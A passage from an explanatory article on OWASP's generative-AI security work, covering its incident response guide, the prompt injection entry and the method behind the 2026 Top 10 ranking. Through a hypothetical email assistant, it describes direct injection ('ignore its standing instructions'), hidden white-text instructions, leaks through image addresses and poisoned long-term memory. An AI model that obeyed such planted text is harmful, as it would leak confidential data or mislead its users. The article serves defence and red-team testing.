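Epoch AI's review also shows that OWASP's chosen benchmark, Cybench, is dated. Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" it, scoring so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models. Newer tests are harder and far larger. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute has also moved toward harder, larger tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the institute, reports further gains on capture-the-flag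 exercises and significant gains on simulated multi-step attacks.

A volunteer team cannot match the scale of this work, but the case for more OWASP research is that it can measure other things. Most of the scores in Epoch AI's index measure only whether a model succeeded, not how much help an ordinary user had to give it or how visible the attack was. Defenders need to know both to decide what to watch for, and the second OWASP study examined both.

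Only one benchmark in the index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly concerns defence. It gives models threat-intelligence reports and scores the detection rules they write. This task is close to the work James described at AbbVie, and a company could use a similar test to check whether its own models do it well.

### James's part and the Incident Response Guide

James led the initiative that produced both exploit reports, but her part in the experiments is unclear. OWASP credits the first report to its "CTI Layer Team" and the second to the GenAI Security Project, and its summaries name no individuals. As leader of a volunteer group, she may have designed the tests and written the reports, or only run meetings.

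James's contribution to a third publication, OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (28 July 2025), is better documented. The guide lists 22 contributors, with Nakayama first and James second. The list is not alphabetical, so the order may reflect how much each person did, though the guide does not attribute sections to anyone.

The guide is for security staff who have to respond when a generative AI system goes wrong and who may know little about such systems. Its contributors realised their employers would probably give them this job, and they found little public advice on it. Their definition of an AI incident includes cases without an attacker. For example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The guide helps staff tell an AI failure from an ordinary break-in. A model that starts to misclassify one kind of case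 after retraining may have learned from poisoned data, while an unauthorised login key points to a conventional intrusion. The guide then covers how to prepare for, detect, contain and recover from attacks on a company's own AI systems, its supply chain and outside model providers. It supplements a company's existing response plan.

In November 2026, OWASP's *Initiatives* described the group's purpose as advising security operations teams on threats and incident response, and did not mention exploits.

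OWASP's website is inconsistent about who leads the initiative. On 15 May 2026, the page *AI Threat Intelligence and Response* listed Nakayama and James as leaders. On 22 May, a page with the same title listed Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross and gave a different meeting schedule. This may be an editing mistake, because the later page also displayed news from other OWASP initiatives, and OWASP also lists Kumar as a leader of the Top 10 initiative. Nakayama's biography still called him co-lead in November. No public source gives a date for any change of leadership.

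## The OWASP entry on prompt injection

James also works on the Top 10 list. In August 2025 she told Daws that she led its entry on prompt injection, had co-written the project's guide to red teaming generative AI, and spent time developing hostile inputs. She is still listed as Prompt Injection Lead in her 2026 OWASP biography.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, dated 23 January 2025, lists James eleventh among 27 contributors and does not attribute passages to anyone. James does not appear to lead OWASP's wider red-team work. RVAsec, a security conference, describes Jason Ross, second on the same list, as co-leader of that initiative.

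Her leadership of the entry is harder to verify. Health-ISAC also named her as the entry's lead in December 2024, so three sources agree, but all three may rest on her own account. When OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition, it described brainstorming, voting and feedback by a large group and named no leads for individual entries. OWASP (2026) credited "hundreds of AI security experts" when it announced the next edition, again without naming entry leads. Cyber Security News names Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros as leaders of the 2026 edition as a whole.

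OWASP's page on its Top 10 initiative lists prompt injection as one of ten workstreams. It also lists seven workstream leads, without matching them to entries. James is not among them, but the list seems incomplete, so her absence is only weak evidence against her being a lead. Most likely she has coordinated a group's work on the entry, and the ideas below belong to the group.

### Instructions and content in one stream

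OWASP defines prompt injection as input that makes a language model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. The input need not come from the user or be visible on the screen, according to a summary of OWASP's 2026 list by Respan (2026), which sells tests of AI systems.

The weakness comes from how an application sends text to its model. Before each answer, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, the user's request, and any documents or search results into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers label the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction.

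Older software had a similar problem with databases. A website would insert a visitor's text into a database command, and an attacker could type something that the database treated as a further command. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Wilson, who founded the Top 10, told the security company ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed like a comparable problem, which developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that he now considers it unavoidable.

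Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, and it is hard to see how they could have a complete one. People often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as an attached checklist. A model that treated every document as inert text could not do this.

### An email assistant and its permissions

AppSecEngineer, a security training company, distinguishes two forms of the attack. In direct injection, the user types the harmful instruction. In indirect injection, the instruction is in outside material that the model reads, such as a web page or a file.

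Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarises email. An employee who tells it to ignore its standing instructions and write the summary as a poem is attempting a direct injection. Another employee might ask for an ordinary summary of an email from a caterer, who has hidden a line in white text on a white background. The line tells any AI system that processes the email to call the caterer the company's preferred supplier. If the assistant repeats that description as fact, the caterer has carried out an indirect injection.

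The employee in the first case already had the access he or she used. Direct injection does the most harm when an assistant can reach things its user cannot, as a public chatbot connected to customer records might. Indirect injection lets an outsider use the employee's access.

The possible harm depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can only read one message at a time and display a summary, the worst outcome is a misleading summary and perhaps a mistaken sandwich order. If it can read the whole mailbox and send messages, a similar hidden line could make it forward a confidential contract to the caterer. Respan gives a nearly identical example of excessive functionality in the 2026 list, in which a tool that only needs to read a mailbox can also send from it.

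A model without permission to send mail may still leak part of a message by writing it into a web address, because some programs automatically load images from addresses in a text. The 2026 edition added this kind of leak to its entry on output handling, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by the security company Invicti that quotes the document at length.

If the assistant saves the caterer's line in its long-term notes, deleting the original message does not end the damage, because every later session starts from the altered notes. The 2026 entry on prompt injection covers this case. It also covers instructions hidden in images and audio, which Invicti says most systems have no defence against.

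### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's main advice in the 2026 entry is to assume that the boundary around the model's instructions will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach. The edition's leaders say, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

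If a filter stops 99% of injected instructions, the chance that at least one gets through in 300 independent attempts is about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can learn from each failure, which makes the defender's position worse. Filters are still worth having because they reduce the number of successful attacks, but a company cannot rely on them to protect anything important.

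For the email assistant, OWASP's advice means that ordinary code holds the mailbox password, and the model can only request actions. The code checks each request against fixed rules. It might let the model read today's messages, refuse every request to send, and strip links and images from the summary before displaying it. An injected instruction can change the model's requests but not the rules. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. He also recommends short-lived credentials that a company can revoke.

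AbbVie's conversion of threat reports into STIX would suit this design, although the company has not described its safeguards. The model may read text that attackers wrote, but the task doesn't require it to send messages, and software can reject any output that is not valid STIX. An attacker might still get a false but correctly formatted object into the database, such as one that blames the wrong group for an intrusion.

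The design is also weaker when the job requires a dangerous permission. An assistant that answers suppliers has to send mail to outsiders, and no fixed rule can separate every proper reply from an improper one. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, worries that security teams will respond by adding approval steps, even though nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates new behaviour each time. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt.

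He is probably right about approvals, since an employee who must approve fifty drafts a day will soon stop reading them closely. But a fixed limit does not require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. A rule against attaching files to outside mail works no matter why the agent tries to attach one, whereas detection comes too late if a contract has already left the company.

### How red teams test the limits

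The red-teaming guide divides testing into four areas, which fit the email assistant well. Testers first examine whether the model follows instructions planted in documents, then whether the application's filters and standing instructions prevent this. Next they look at the surrounding system, including its storage and connections to other software. Finally, they study the assistant as employees and other agents interact with it.

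A harmless test is to plant a request for the assistant to mention a particular colour in its summary, then count how often the colour appears over repeated trials, because the same request may fail once and work the next time. The guide contrasts this with conventional red teaming, which usually has a definite result, such as a stolen administrator's password. It recommends statistical thresholds instead of pass or fail.

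Even if the planted request fails in all of 100 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that read 1,000 such messages might obey 30 of them. Respan also cautions that a high resistance rate describes only one set of tests, with one scope and one budget.

The permission rules need a different test, where the tester assumes the injection has worked. The tester gives the code a forbidden request, such as sending a dummy file to an outside test account, and checks that the code refuses it. The results depend little on chance, so a few runs per rule are enough. The hard part is thinking of every route by which data could leave, including the image addresses described above.

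The guide describes itself as an introductory primer and says more detailed procedures will come later. It advises companies to start by testing applications that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and to retest after each fix.

### How the 2026 ranking combines votes and incidents

Prompt injection came first in the edition that OWASP published on 3 August 2026, as it had in 2023 and 2025. Most of the other risks moved:

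| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intention |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Confidential data leaves by an unauthorised route |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The model has too many tools or permissions, or too much autonomy |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Outside models, data or components are compromised |
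| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone tampers with the data or training that shapes the model |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Wrong but credible output influences a decision or action |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Outsiders extract instructions or other text hidden from users |
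| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws affect the search system that selects text for the model |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to classify. The project's leaders gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one-quarter, so that a single noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of people.

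Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs all report these figures, and ReversingLabs also interviewed Wilson about the data. OWASP's own announcement mentions only "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" and gives no weights. None of them explains how the project turned votes and incident counts into scores it could combine.

The simplest method would be to score each risk from 0 to 100 on both measures and take a weighted average. The invented scores below show the effect:

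| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Total at 75/25 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 96 | 4 | 73.0 | 50.0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 72 | 70 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Excessive agency | 68 | 66 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 96 | 39.0 | 58.0 |

With the vote weighted at 75% and the incident record at 25%, one point in the vote offsets three points in the incident record. Prompt injection leads disclosure by 24 points in the vote, enough to offset a deficit of up to 72 points in incidents, and its actual deficit is 66. With equal weights, prompt injection would drop to last of the four.

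OWASP probably used more than the risks' average positions to rank them. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so its weighted average position would be 3.5 at best (three-quarters of 1 plus one-quarter of 11). Disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. If it was second on both measures, its average would be 2 and it would have ranked first, so the project must have taken account of the size of the lead in the vote or made some other adjustment.

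### Why the public record contains few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates the risk because it leaves out attacks that companies spend money to prevent.

That is plausible, but it seems to conflict with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if the successful defences are limits on what the model is permitted to do. An injected instruction may fool an assistant but cause no reportable incident because the assistant has no permission to do harm.

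But if such limits were working widely, incidents of excessive agency should also be rare, and they are not. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Some organisations evidently give their models too much power, and attackers should be able to exploit those models through prompt injection.

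Another explanation is that databases record many injections under their consequences. If the email assistant forwards a contract because of a hidden line, an analyst could file the incident as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or excessive agency. According to Respan, the 2026 list's definition of excessive agency includes damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. The victim may also notice the leak but never find the white text that caused it. This explanation accounts for both the low count for injection and the high count for excessive agency, but it is not proven, because a model can also misuse its permissions without an attacker.

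Both explanations would justify a high rank for prompt injection. Practitioners may instead be overestimating a famous attack, which would be less welcome to OWASP. The "defense effect" alone cannot rule this out, since anyone could use the same argument to keep a widely feared but harmless risk at the top of the list.

To help decide, researchers could take a random sample of the incidents the project has filed under disclosure and excessive agency and trace each one to its cause. If many began with an injected instruction, the databases list injections under other names. If few did, researchers could then compare organisations with strong and weak defences. If OWASP's explanation is right, injections should be much more common where defences are weak. A low rate in both groups would suggest that practitioners have ranked the risk too high.
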